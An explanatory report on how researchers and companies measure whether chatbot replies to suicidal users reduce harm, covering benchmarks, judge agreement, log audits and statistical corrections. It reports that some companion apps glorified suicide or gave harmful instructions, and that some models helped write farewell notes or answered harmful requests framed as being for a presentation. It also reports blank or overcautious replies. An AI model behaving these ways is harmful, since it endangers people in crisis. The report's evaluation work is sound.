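# Measuring whether chatbot crisis responses actually reduce harm

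## What a crisis response is and what reducing harm would mean

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are computer programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Some people tell them that they want to die. More than a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide or self-harm each week, according to an estimate in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026). The chatbot usually replies with concern and the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, where trained people help those in acute distress by phone, text or chat. In *Chatbot Safety*, Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, writes that showing this number has become the gold standard for a safe reply, although little data suggests that it works. Here, a reply works if fewer people attempt suicide, or die by it,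 than would have if the chatbot had answered differently.

### The parts of a crisis response

A crisis response is everything a chatbot service does when a user shows signs of suicide risk. The chatbot's reply is one part. Other parts run on separate software, and some involve human staff.

The service first has to recognise the risk. Anthropic's post on user well-being describes a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations on Claude.ai and flags possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life) and fiction centred on suicide. A request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something different after the user has admitted despair. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to read later requests in the light of earlier ones. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry such context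 between conversations for a limited time.

A chatbot that has noticed a risk can ask whether the user is in danger now, has a plan, or has someone nearby. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, a systematic review by Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), found that chatbots generally assessed risk poorly and referred users to help late.

A crisis response can also withhold dangerous information. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and separate classifiers block replies that break the rule, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The clinical reason is that reducing access to a person's preferred method is among the most effective ways to prevent suicide, as Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, told Psychiatric Times (2025).

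A referral is a recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation. ChatGPT names 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory elsewhere. On Claude.ai, the referral appears in a banner triggered by the classifier rather than by the model that writes the reply. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner offers helplines and a digital safety plan. The plan is a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Once shown, the banner does not reappear for about two hours. Google's *An update on our mental health work* describes a different design for Gemini, in which a one-touch panel for calling, texting or chatting with a crisis line stays available for the rest of the conversation.

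After the referral, the chatbot can keep talking or pull back. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm risk calls for Claude to remain supportive while encouraging contact with other people. The service may also switch models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would route some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. According to a statement by the head of ChatGPT, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the switch is temporary and happens message by message. A user may therefore talk to two models in one conversation without choosing either.

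The newest part of a crisis response is an alert to someone the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how an adult user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation. Trained reviewers then assess the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice that includes none of the chat. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts. The adult feature works only if the user has already set it up, and NPR's reporter found that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her or her editor.

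A study that attributes an effect to "the crisis response" has to specify which of these parts its users received, and that can change within a single conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

### Thoughts, attempts and deaths

The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a widely used interview and questionnaire from Columbia University, grades suicidal ideation in five steps, from a wish to be dead or not to wake up, through active thoughts of suicide, to a specific plan that the person has some intention of carrying out. It defines a suicide attempt as a potentially self-injurious act with at least some wish to die, even if the act causes no injury. In *Definitions*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention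 (CDC) defines suicide as a death from self-directed injurious behaviour with intent to die.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, defines self-harm as intentional self-poisoning or injury, whatever its apparent purpose, so the term includes suicide attempts as well as acts with no suicidal aim. A trial's result for self-harm therefore cannot be converted into a result for suicide attempts, or vice versa.

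Some of these events are far more common than others. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that in 2024, 14.3 million US adults seriously thought about suicide, 4.6 million made a plan, and 2.2 million attempted it. It also reports 48,824 suicide deaths. For every death, roughly 290 adults had serious thoughts of suicide and 45 made an attempt, though these ratios are slightly imprecise because the deaths include people under 18. CDC's *Suicide and Self-Harm Injury* puts the death rate at 14.4 per 100,000 people. The adult figures hardly changed in the following year's national survey by the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA, 2026), which found serious thoughts in 5.3% of adults and attempts in 0.9%. Both figures were higher among 12- to 17-year-olds, at 10.3% and 2.9%.

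Suicide deaths are counted from death certificates, while figures for suicidal thoughts and attempts depend on what people are willing to report in surveys. WHO's *Suicide prevention* estimates about 20 attempts for each suicide worldwide, less than half the American ratio, but the difference may mean little because the counts depend so heavily on who asks and how. Survey figures can also be uncertain because some people don't give a clear answer. When SAMHSA first asked adolescents about self-harm without suicidal intent, 11.2% said they had done so in the past year, but another 5.6% preferred not to answer and 2.9% were unsure.

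### From the reply to the outcome

A chatbot's reply can affect injury or death only by changing the user's use of help or state of mind, either of which can then change their behaviour.

Most of what users report belongs to the second link. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative and 16% went to sleep. None reported contacting a helpline, even where the chatbot kept recommending one. Respondents wrote from memory, without transcripts, and only four described active suicidal ideation at the time, so the accounts reveal little about suicide attempts. They do show that the second link has two strands, using help and getting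 through the dangerous hour. Someone who ignores the referral and goes to sleep has not used any help but may have got through that hour. Ajmani and colleagues include both strands in their definition of a responsible response, which should make a person readier to take a positive step and de-escalate any harmful one they intend.

Different parts of a crisis response can reduce harm at different stages. A referral to a crisis line depends almost entirely on the user making contact, so it can prevent very few attempts if very few users do. Withholding information about methods works at a much later stage and could save a life even if the user feels no better and calls nobody. An alert to a trusted contact can help a user who is reluctant to reach out, but it depends on what the contact does next. Evidence that users ignore crisis line numbers therefore counts against referrals, but not against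 withholding information or alerting a contact.

Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. A person may call a crisis line and feel no different when they hang up, or feel calmer that night but attempt suicide a month later. This is why Kelly and colleagues ask for studies that follow users over time and record clinical outcomes.

### Compared with what?

Some people who confide in chatbots will die by suicide, and Insel points out that the same is true of some people who confide in therapists. A count of deaths among users therefore cannot by itself show whether the chatbot helped or hurt. A response reduces harm if the people who receive it come to less harm than they would have after a different response. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so researchers have to estimate the unobserved one from another group that resembles the first as closely as possible.

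Whether a crisis response reduces harm then depends on the response it is compared with. Suppose that 970 of 10,000 users who have disclosed suicidal thoughts would attempt suicide within a year if they received a new crisis response. The numbers in this example are invented.

| The alternative for the same 10,000 people | People attempting suicide under the alternative | Apparent effect of the new response |
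|---|---|---|
| No crisis response | 1,000 | 30 fewer |
| A banner only | 980 | 10 fewer |
| An older model | 1,030 | 60 fewer |
| A longer supportive conversation | 950 | 20 more |

All four lines could be true at once. The new response would look best compared with the older model, which in this example does worse than no crisis response, and harmful compared with the longer conversation.

Companies mostly publish comparisons with an older model, and they score the chatbot's replies rather than what happens to users. In tests of extended conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic judged the replies of Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025, appropriate in 86% and 78% of scenarios, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. These results are good evidence that the replies improved by Anthropic's own standard, but they cannot show that either generation does better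 than a plain banner.

"No crisis response" also needs defining. It could mean that the chatbot carries on as if nothing had happened, or that the person had no chatbot to turn to. In the second case, the chatbot's effect depends on what the person would have done instead. About a third of the respondents to Ajmani and colleagues said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time, so without the chatbot they may have talked to nobody. The same conversation could leave someone worse off if they would otherwise have woken a friend.

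Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead if researchers look only at the people who took up the offer. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing everyone as assigned, whether or not they used what they were given. Suppose that a service shows 10,000 users a one-touch call button and another 10,000 a plain telephone number. Only 500 press the button, and because these tend to be the people in the worst state, 100 of them later attempt suicide. That is 20%, against 10% (1,000 people) in the group with the plain number, so the button appears to double the risk. But if 990 people in the whole button group made an attempt, the fair comparison is 990 with 1,000, a small benefit. This comparison is also more useful to the service, which can decide who sees the button but not who presses it.

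### How a response could do harm

One danger is that the reply leads the user to stop disclosing. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested an openly available model, OLMo-2-32b, in multi-turn conversations. As signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking, the opposite of good clinical practice. The test measured the model's replies, so harm to users is a plausible inference. One respondent to Ajmani and colleagues described growing frustration with a chatbot that "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline".

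A chatbot that keeps the conversation going may instead replace human contact, which worried several of the 16 clinicians and advocates whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed. Respondents who used a chatbot often chose it because they feared judgement or did not want to burden anyone. The chatbot may relieve those fears for a night without resolving them.

Police involvement is a third possibility. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. But a referral to a crisis line can still lead to police involvement indirectly. Crisis lines generally keep calls confidential, but according to Anthropic's help page, there is an exception when the person answering believes there is an immediate and serious risk. A frightened relative who receives an alert may also call the police. Someone who asked only to talk and then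 had officers at the door may say less next time. Alerts can also reach the wrong person. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 40% of respondents had turned to AI after a distressing event in a relationship, and one said the only person they could normally rely on was the boyfriend they were having problems with.

Finally, referrals can overload crisis lines. Callers already wait when demand is high, and every needless referral may lengthen the wait for somebody in danger. The number of needless referrals depends on how well the service detects risk, which researchers describe with three measures.

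Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. Insel reports that Slingshot studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash, its chatbot for psychological support. An AI judge marked 800 of them as high risk, and Ash's own classifier had caught 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found 80 more that were truly high risk. If all 456 were true cases, the classifier caught 456 of 536, a sensitivity of 85%. Insel gives a much lower miss rate of 3 in 800 because it is based on Ash's whole response, and Ash replied appropriately in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. Neither figure includes conversations that the AI judge overlooked.

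Specificity is the share of non-cases that a test leaves unflagged. If 9,990 conversations involve no suicide risk and a classifier leaves 9,890 of them unflagged, its specificity is 99%, and it has raised 100 false alarms. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true ones, and false alarms can pull it down sharply when the base rate (how common the event is) is low. If there are also 10 conversations with a real risk and the classifier catches 9, it has flagged 109 conversations in total, of which about 8% are true cases.

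Anthropic says that it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. That policy is easy to defend for a banner that the user can dismiss. A false alarm that reaches a parent or brings the police does far more harm, so a classifier accurate enough to trigger the banner may not be accurate enough to trigger such an alert.

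## What tests of chatbot replies measure

Most research on crisis responses grades the chatbot's words. Kelly and colleagues searched for studies from January 2020 to December 2025 in which generative AI chatbots discussed suicide or self-harm. They found 29 papers, 20 of which only audited replies. In the usual design, a pretend user discloses a risk, the chatbot answers, and a judge compares the answer with a list of what clinicians want to see.

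### From a pretend user to a score

Spring Health, a mental health company, built an openly available test called VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test works.

The test uses 100 fictional users, or personas: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and a control group of 10 at no risk. Each has an age, a history, a degree of isolation and a tendency either to disclose openly or to hint. A language model plays each persona in conversation with the chatbot being tested. In early versions, the model wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then told it to write as the persona would and to leave once the conversation stopped being useful, and many simulated users now quit in apparent frustration. A full run has two conversations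 per persona, each with up to 30 turns.

Another language model, the judge, then reads each transcript and answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no. They cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, talked supportively, and kept to the proper limits of an AI. For each of these five topics, the questions start with the most dangerous failures. As soon as the judge finds a failure, it stops and rates the chatbot on that topic as either "High Potential for Harm" or "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". It rates the chatbot "Best Practice" on a topic only if it finds no failures.

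The result is a table of ratings for each topic. In a hypothetical test of 200 conversations, suppose 20 involve no suicide risk, and in 45 of the other 180 the judge finds a high potential for harm in how the chatbot guided users to human help. The table would show 25% for that failure.

VERA-MH tests only the text of a chatbot's reply and leaves out other parts of a crisis response, such as banners and any handover to human staff. Belli and colleagues describe it as a test of safety rather than efficacy, meaning that it checks replies against current good practice but does not measure whether they make anyone better.

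Other tests use people as both users and judges. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 43 therapists and trainees played the users and coded 829 replies by hand. This makes the users' language more natural, but the process is too slow to repeat for every new model.

### How well the judges agree

An automated judge is useful only if it reaches the verdicts that clinicians would. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, using an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten personas. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the judge model scored 0.81 against their majority view. Three other judge models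 scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

These figures are good for such a difficult subject, but some of the disagreements were serious. When two clinicians differed, they most often split between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". The judge models also missed 15% to 23% of the cases that most clinicians rated highly harmful. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric, so outside clinicians might agree less.

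The simulated users were less convincing than the judges. Clinicians' ratings matched a simulated user's intended level of risk 72% of the time, but its intended openness only 37% of the time. This weakens the test in the cases that matter most, because Kelly and colleagues found that chatbots did worst when a disclosure was ambiguous or the risk was moderate.

Companies report similar scores from their own tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated graders rated a new version of GPT-5 91% compliant with OpenAI's desired behaviour, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who reviewed replies on mental health topics agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. This is much weaker agreement than the 0.77 for VERA-MH, which is corrected for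 chance. If clinicians approved of half the replies, they would agree half the time by guessing, and 71–77% would become roughly 0.42–0.54 on the VERA-MH scale.

OpenAI also warned that it had chosen test conversations likely to go wrong, so the error rates do not represent ordinary conversations. A score of 91% does not mean that 9% of ChatGPT users in crisis receive a bad reply. The figures are more than a year old. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a newer test that was developed with more than 80 licensed experts and covers more than emergencies.

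### What a score can hide

Kelly and colleagues found that chatbots were generally good at empathy and validation but often gave generic replies. Leading commercial models did better than openly available ones and many companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner.

A larger test found a similar gap between sympathy and practical help. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations in advance, so every model received the same messages. Each conversation has its own checklist of items weighted from 1 to 20. Three judge models vote on whether the reply satisfies each item, and the score is the satisfied items' share of the total weight. A reply that satisfies items worth 20 and 10 but misses another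 worth 10 scores 30 out of 40, or 75%.

The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Reference answers prepared by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the checklist, so this score shows only that a reply can satisfy it. The median model satisfied 94.5% of the items on avoiding harmful content, 70.3% of those on practical resources and 46.0% of those on calming the situation.

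Even when a model in DistressBench had fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one item on resources in 35.3% of conversations. The usual fault was advice that was too general or incomplete, so the figure is easy to misread as the share of conversations with no referral. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed item and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77.0% named a crisis line or emergency service. By contrast, Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported the same month that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

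Some of these "misses" also occur because DistressBench grades only the chatbot's last reply. In 21% of the longer conversations that the researchers examined, the chatbot had earlier suggested a route to help but did not repeat it at the end. The chatbot got no credit for the earlier suggestion, even though a user could still scroll up and find it.

Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to better care. Longer replies tended to score higher. The leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 across all the models, and it fell from first to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. That adjustment may be too harsh, since a safety plan takes many words to write out, but it is unknown whether people in crisis read replies that long.

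Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6%, ahead of Fable 5's 69.4%. But Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts, compared with 1.7% for Fable 5.1, and each blank scored zero. In the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 scored higher, with 74.9% to Fable 5.1's 72.6%. Fable 5 returned blanks much more often when the user was increasingly agitated (34.2%) than when the user was planning suicide (0.8%). A test that treats refusal as safe would have passed all of these blanks. The researchers reached the models through a developer interface, so users of the Claude app may not have seen the same blanks.

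### When the user turns the referral down

Someone who confides in a chatbot may not want to talk to anyone else. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how chatbots respond when a user turns down a recommendation to seek outside help. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. The user opened with a statement adapted from the C-SSRS, expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". This continued until the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had refused ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

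Every conversation in the audit contained a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Kelly and colleagues had found that chatbots often took several turns to give one. Newer models probably explain some of the difference, but the audit's opening statements were also unusually plain.

The chatbots differed widely from one another after the first refusal. Nepal and colleagues defined persistence as the number of refusals after which a chatbot was still recommending outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending outside help after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations. Across all chatbots, 27.4% of conversations still contained a referral after the tenth refusal.

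The user's level of risk mattered less than the choice of chatbot. On average, chatbots kept giving referrals through only 1.26 more refusals when users expressed intent than when they expressed a passive wish to be dead. Risk made more difference after the change of subject, when the chatbot returned to the referral in 68.4% of conversations that opened with intent and 40.0% of those that opened with a passive wish.

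The researchers could compare an older and a newer version of five chatbots, and the newer version persisted less in all five. In the two OpenAI pairs, persistence fell by about half. In the two Claude pairs, persistence was already close to zero in the older version, so it could not fall much.

Persistence was only one of the ways in which the chatbots differed:

| After the user refused | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
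|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of refusals sustained (out of 10) | 9.94 | 8.17 | 0.01 |
| Replies asking about the user's safety | 2.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Replies asking about barriers to getting help | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Replies offering to continue the conversation | 0.7% | 94.6% | 100.0% |
| Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | 99.3% | 89.3% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash's replies kept repeating the referral but hardly ever included a question about whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5's replies often included that question but seldom repeated the referral. Across all 17 chatbots, the sooner the referrals stopped, the more likely the replies were to present the chatbot as the user's source of support.

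Almost none of the replies tried to find out why the user had refused help. The chatbots urged outside help in 8,818 replies but asked what stood in the way of getting it in only 173 of them (2.0%). Nepal and colleagues contrast this with gatekeeper training, which teaches ordinary people to ask about suicide and persuade someone to accept help. Working through the person's reasons for refusing is central to that persuasion. Someone who fears a visit from the police needs a different answer from someone who has already called a crisis line and found it useless.

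Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be, which makes it hard to turn persistence into a score. A user who would have agreed at the fourth request is worse off if the chatbot stops after the first, but another might close the app at the second request and spend the night alone. Without knowing how common these users are, nobody can say whether the newer versions are better or worse.

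Existing tests differ in how they score repetition. DistressBench gives credit for a referral only if it appears in the last reply, which favours repetition, while VERA-MH marks down repetitive replies. The same change to a chatbot could therefore raise its score on one test and lower it on the other. Until there is evidence about how these behaviours affect users, reporting each one separately, as in the table above, is more informative than adding them together.

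The audit also tested chatbots without the instructions and safety features that consumer apps may add. On Claude.ai, for instance, the crisis banner may supply a referral that Claude's reply leaves out. The simulated user also refused in the same words every time, whereas a real person might explain why or change their mind.

### From a better score to less harm

Suppose a chatbot's score rises from 77% to 91%. Concluding that fewer of its users will attempt suicide requires assuming that the judges apply the rubric correctly, that real users resemble the pretend ones, that meeting the rubric's items makes a reply good, and that a good reply changes what people do.

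The evidence is strongest for the judges, mixed for the pretend users, and weak on whether a reply that satisfies more items is a better one. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would send particular replies to a user. The replies they would send satisfied 66.5% of the items on average, compared with 58.2% for the replies they would not, which is a small difference in the right direction. The clinicians agreed quite well about individual items but hardly at all about which replies to send. Two clinicians may both see that a reply names a crisis line and still disagree about whether it would help the person reading it.

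These tests provide no direct evidence for the final assumption, that a good reply changes what people do. Their rubrics record expert opinion about good replies, and nobody has calibrated the scores against what later happened to users. Calibration might show that ten extra points are associated with fewer suicide attempts, that they make no difference, or that one item accounts for the whole benefit. An item's weight in DistressBench reflects only how important a clinician considered it in that conversation. Weighting every item equally barely changes the ranking of the models, so the ranking is robust to the choice of weights, but this does not show that the rubrics contain the right items.

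Expert opinion is still a sensible place to start. The VERA-MH rubric draws on clinical guidelines, suicide prevention frameworks and comments from people who have had suicidal thoughts. Research on human care also supports some of its advice. *Independent Clinical Evaluation* cites evidence that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. But a clinician can watch the patient's reaction, arrange another appointment and act on the answer. A chatbot can do much less in response, so the same question may not have the same effect.

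Other items have a weaker justification. Every DistressBench checklist began with an item on disclaimers because the drafting instructions called for one. Clinicians kept it but gave it little weight. The median model satisfied only 8.3% of these items, so adding disclaimers would raise its score. A user who has just admitted wanting to die might find a disclaimer a useful reminder to seek human help, or might feel brushed off.

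### Catching dangerous replies before release

A developer does not need outcome data to hold back a chatbot that encourages suicide or explains how to do it, because the possible harm is obvious and there is no benefit to weigh against it. The best argument for tests with simulated users is that they can find such behaviour without exposing anyone in crisis to it.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ran 960 simulated conversations on the public versions of companion apps and general chatbots. The companion apps averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general chatbots. When the simulated user was planning suicide, some of the apps' replies glorified it or gave harmful instructions. Six experts approved the definitions of these behaviours but did not check the judge model's verdicts, so the exact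 counts are uncertain, though the gap is large enough to matter.

Repeated tests can also show whether developers have fixed a problem. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-commercial evaluator of AI systems, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, a clear improvement over older ones such as GPT-4o, but a few still helped with tasks such as writing farewell notes. Advice on keeping lethal means out of reach has improved too. Kelly and colleagues found no chatbot that offered it unprompted, but in the audit by Nepal and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna gave such advice in 97.3% of its replies after a refusal, while Grok 4.7 never did.

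Rare failures are much harder to catch. Transluce's total is about 650 conversations for each version. If a chatbot gave a dangerous reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a test of that size would miss the problem 94% of the time. Yet with a million users discussing suicide or self-harm each week, about 100 would receive such a reply even if each had only one conversation. Finding failures this rare requires far larger tests or a search through real conversations, such as the 20,000 Ash conversations that Slingshot examined.

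## Finding crisis conversations in the logs

To learn how its crisis response performs in real use, a service must first find the relevant conversations among far more than it can read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the messages it must review. Services therefore search in stages. A classifier scans every conversation and flags possible crises. A slower judge, either a language model or a clinician, then reads some of the flagged conversations and decides whether the risk is real and whether the chatbot responded properly. The service can then estimate how many of its users show signs of risk and how often the chatbot fails to respond properly to them.

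### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. Only the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without planning or intent, so dividing one figure by the other does not give the number of messages per person at risk.

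Journalists usually convert the user figure into a number of people. Insel gives 1.2 million people a week, which is 0.15% of about 800 million users. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million, and Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied that by the old percentage to get 1.35 million. The extra 150,000 people are an extrapolation from ChatGPT's growth, since nobody had measured whether the newer users were as likely to be in crisis as the earlier ones. The weekly figure also can't be compared with the annual surveys by CDC and SAMHSA, because the 1.35 million could be the same people every week or, at the other extreme, different people each week, which would total 70 million over a year.

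OpenAI also reported that replies about suicide and self-harm failed to fully meet its standard 65% less often than with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. This estimate comes from real use, so it is more informative than a score on test conversations. But OpenAI did not give the starting rate. Drops from 20% to 7% and from 2% to 0.7% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many people with a poor reply.

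OpenAI warned that because crisis conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change all these figures significantly. It also expected its estimates to shift as its definitions, methods and users changed.

Later results from live use are less precise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early measurements from A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users. On suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 Instant did about as well as its predecessor and GPT-5.1 Thinking did better, both with low statistical confidence. A hypothetical example shows why confidence can be low. If 100,000 people try a new model for a week, about 150 will show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1 in 50 of those gets a bad reply, the test will contain three bad replies. A model with a 50% higher rate of bad replies would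 produce four or five, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

The same problem makes a newer result hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable replies in simulated self-harm conversations fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in its live experiment. The simulations may exaggerate a weakness that real users rarely encounter, or the experiment may have been too small to detect an increase. OpenAI gave no counts from the experiment that would help decide between these explanations.

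### More false alarms than true cases

If 0.05% of messages show a real risk, a million messages contain 500 true cases. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% catches 450 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,500 messages, which adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only 31% of the 1,450 flagged messages are true cases. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the true cases.

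False alarms are a bigger problem when counting users rather than messages, because each message is another chance to flag a user by mistake. If someone with no suicidal thoughts sends 50 messages in a week, the same classifier has a 4.9% chance of flagging at least one of them. A service that counted everyone with a flagged message would therefore report a share of users more than 30 times OpenAI's 0.15%, and nearly all of the users it counted would be false alarms. A credible count of users needs a much stricter test or a second check.

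Epidemiologists have a standard way to allow for such errors, the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line removes the false alarms, and the bottom line adjusts for the cases the classifier missed. In the example, the classifier flagged 0.145% of messages. The formula gives (0.00145 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0005, the true figure of 0.05%.

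The correction works only if the assumed specificity is almost exactly right. Suppose the true specificity is 99.95% but the analyst assumes 99.9%. The classifier raises 500 false alarms instead of 1,000 and flags 950 messages in all. The analyst subtracts about 1,000 false alarms from 950 flags and estimates a prevalence of −0.006%, which is obviously wrong. If the analyst instead assumes 99.95% when the truth is 99.9%, the estimate is 0.106%, which looks plausible but is twice the real figure.

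Measuring specificity this precisely requires reviewers to read many messages. In 10,000 ordinary messages, a classifier with 99.9% specificity would raise about 10 false alarms and one with 99.95% about 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 100,000 messages, the expected counts are 100 and 50, which is a large enough gap to tell the two classifiers apart. OpenAI published neither the sensitivity nor the specificity behind its October 2025 estimates, so outsiders cannot correct them or judge how far off they might be.

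### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), Slingshot's study of its chatbot Ash, reports its counts more openly. It used random samples of 10,000 conversations each from September and December 2025. Four of the six authors worked for Slingshot. All the users had agreed to the use of their data, and people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

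A language model screened each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. The researchers compared its results with those of Ash's safety classifier, which displays a banner with crisis resources. When the model flagged a risk and the classifier did not, two clinical psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement. The psychologists assessed whether the risk was real and whether Ash had supplied crisis resources in its reply.

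| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts needed to flag a conversation | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as showing a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact somebody but did not name a helpline. In the third, the user's urge to self-harm passed during the conversation, and the user later left a comment thanking Ash. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, which seems fair. The third also shows a weakness in the measure. Because it records whether crisis resources appeared, it counts a conversation that apparently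 helped as a failure, and it would count a useless one as a success if Ash gave a phone number.

The researchers also ran Ash through published safety tests and found much higher failure rates than in real use. Ash gave direct answers in 11.27% of runs on a set of 30 questions about suicide. In another test, it gave harmful replies to 10.0% of prompts about self-harm and suicide once the user added that the request was for a presentation. By comparison, the three failures in the audit amount to 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations.

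Very little of that gap can be credited to real users being easier to keep safe. The tests consisted of provocative or sensitive prompts, while most real conversations contained no sign of risk. The tests also used Ash without its classifier, whereas in the audit either the classifier or the reply could supply the resources. The meaning of "failure" differed too. A conversation in which Ash gave both a crisis line number and dangerous information would have passed the audit. In the 30-question test, a direct answer was not always a bad one, since some of the questions carried very little risk. Ash answered only 5.25% of the lowest-risk questions directly, compared with 100% for GPT-5, so Ash may be too cautious.

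### Failures out of how many?

A failure rate should divide the number of failures by the number of conversations in which the service could have failed. The choice makes an enormous difference to the result of the audit:

| Three failures out of | Number of conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Those flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Those flagged, minus the ones psychologists rejected | 536 | 0.56% |
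| Those confirmed by psychologists | 80 | 3.75% |

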